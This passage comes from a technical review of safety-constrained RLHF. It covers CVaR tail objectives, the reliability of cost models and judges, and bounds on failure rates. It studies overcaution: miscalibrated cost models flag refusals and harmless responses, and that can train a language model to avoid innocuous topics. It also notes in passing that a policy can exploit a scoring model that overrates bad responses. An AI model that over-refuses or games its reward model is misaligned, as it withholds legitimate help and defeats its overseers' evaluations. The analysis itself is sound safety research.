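Pooled CVaR offers some protection against a limited change in the mix of prompts, but per-prompt CVaR does not. If no kind of prompt becomes more than k times as common as in the test, the pooled CVaR at α after the change is no worse than the CVaR at α/k before it. This follows from the reweighting view, since an adversary who could multiply probabilities by up to k/α could produce both the change in prompts and the new tail. For example, a limit on the CVaR at 0.1 also limits the average after any change that makes no kind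 of prompt more than ten times as common. To guarantee a limit on the CVaR at 0.1 after such a change, a developer must meet that limit at 0.01 beforehand.

| Result | What it limits | After a change in prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in n tests | Failure rate | The limit rises by up to k times |
| HC-RLHF | Average cost score | No guarantee |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF, training | Average cost score at the exact optimum | No guarantee |
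| Certifiable Safe RLHF, choosing among candidates | Cost score of each response | Holds if one candidate scores within the limit |
| Conformal tail risk control | CVaR of human ratings | Limits the CVaR at a larger α, if kα is at most 1 |

None of the statistical guarantees covers a new attack that was absent from the test prompts, because its frequency has risen from zero. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible input at least a small probability. A dangerous input might then have a probability of one in a billion, so they want methods that can estimate such small probabilities.

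### How harmless responses fill the tail

A tail objective trains on the worst-scoring responses, some of which are harmless but scored wrongly. Suppose a cost model flags 90% of harmful responses but also 1% of harmless ones. The table shows what this model would flag among 10,000 responses as training makes real failures rarer.

| Harmful responses | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Harmless share of flagged responses |
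|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 100 | 99% |

Suppose the cost model wrongly scores 1% of 10,000 responses as harmful. At α = 0.01, training uses only the tail, the 100 responses with the worst scores. If the mistakes score about as badly as the real failures, then once only one response in a thousand is harmful, over 90% of the tail is harmless. Further training mostly teaches the language model to avoid whatever confuses the cost model, perhaps any mention of poison or weapons. Training on the average score includes the same errors, but they make up only 1% of the responses used.

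Harmful responses that the cost model scores well never enter the tail, so training doesn't penalize them. A test that uses the same cost model will miss them too.

Pandit and colleagues provide evidence that Safe RLHF's cost model often flags safe responses as unsafe. They collected 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, and human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. The cost model accepted only 94 of the 1,000, including 86 that the experts had confirmed as safe. It flagged the other 906, of which at least 628 (69%) were safe.

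These figures are hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' report that their cost model classified about 86% of responses correctly. On another benchmark, Pandit and colleagues found that it classified only 7% of cases correctly and flagged most refusals as harmful. One possible explanation is that its scores were all too high by the same amount. That would make a fixed limit of 0 unreliable but would not change which responses fall in the worst tenth. But if the cost model also reacts to alarming words, as Pandit and colleagues argue, it will rank some responses wrongly, which does change which ones fall in the worst tenth.

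Pandit and colleagues also argue that learning from rankings can make a cost model rate a safe response as harmful. Repeated comparisons with an even safer response raise its cost and can outweigh its "safe" label. In their calculation, this takes about two comparisons per label. But Safe RLHF's loss, as they print it, includes a label for each response in every comparison. At that ratio, if the safer response's cost is held fixed at −0.9, the other's ends up at −0.45, which still counts as safe. The argument is stronger against cost models that learn from rankings alone, as HC-RLHF's does.

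### Several scoring models instead of one

A developer can train several scoring models and combine their scores. A common cautious choice is the lowest reward, or the highest cost, among them. This "pessimistic" score makes it harder for a policy to exploit one model that overrates a bad response.

For a tail objective, the same choice can make false alarms much more common. Suppose there are five cost models like the one above, and their errors are independent:

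| Rule | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 90% | 1% |
| Any of the five | 99.999% | 4.9% |
| At least three of the five | 99.1% | 0.001% |

If one response in a thousand is harmful, about 98% of the responses that the pessimistic rule flags are harmless, compared with about 1% of those the majority rule flags. The median of the five scores follows the majority, so it seems better than the worst score for selecting a tail.

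Real scoring models are unlikely to make independent errors, particularly if they learn from the same data. If all five treat the word "lock" as a sign of crime, a majority vote won't correct the mistake. Disagreement between models can help people decide which responses to check, but agreement doesn't show that a score is right.

HC-RLHF is also pessimistic, but about sampling error. Its margin allows for the chance that a sample of responses looks better than the full distribution. A larger sample shrinks the margin but doesn't make the cost model more accurate.

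### Independent judges and human checks

Gains often look smaller when the judge is not the model used to score responses in training. RAD's CVaR version, for example, had a clear lead over Safe RLHF according to its own cost model, but not according to GPT-4o-mini on HarmBench. HC-RLHF shows a similar pattern for helpfulness. Its reward model scored the HC-RLHF Llama model's responses above Safe RLHF's in 70% of the cases where both were safe. GPT-4 rated them better in 55% of comparisons on 100 prompts, with 15% ties. The two evaluations used different prompts, so not all of the difference is due to the judge.

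The results for Certifiable Safe RLHF differ even more between its own cost model and human judges. The cost model rated 14 of Certifiable Safe RLHF's responses to 120 attack prompts as unsafe, compared with 98 of Safe RLHF's. People also favored Certifiable Safe RLHF, but by a much smaller margin. On a broader set of 1,172 prompts, they judged it less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF 455 times, with 40 ties.

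The new cost model also missed failures that the experts caught. It rated 898 of 1,000 Certifiable Safe RLHF responses as safe, but the experts considered 56 of those, or about one in sixteen, unsafe. A developer couldn't use this cost model alone to support a claim about one-in-10,000 failures, however many responses it scored.

People can't read every response in a large test, but a judge model can flag likely failures for them to check. Suppose a developer collects 30,000 responses and uses a judge that catches 90% of failures and flags 1% of harmless responses. People then read about 300 flagged responses. If they find no real failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(0.9 × 30,000), or about 1 in 9,000. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the bound rises to 1 in 5,000.

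The judge's detection rate is the weakest part of this calculation. A developer can measure it on known failures, but it may be lower for new kinds of failure. People should therefore also read a random sample of the responses the judge accepted. Finding no failures among 3,000 of them would show, at 95% confidence, that at most one accepted response in a thousand is harmful. To confirm a rate of one in 10,000 without relying on the judge, people would again have to read 30,000 responses.
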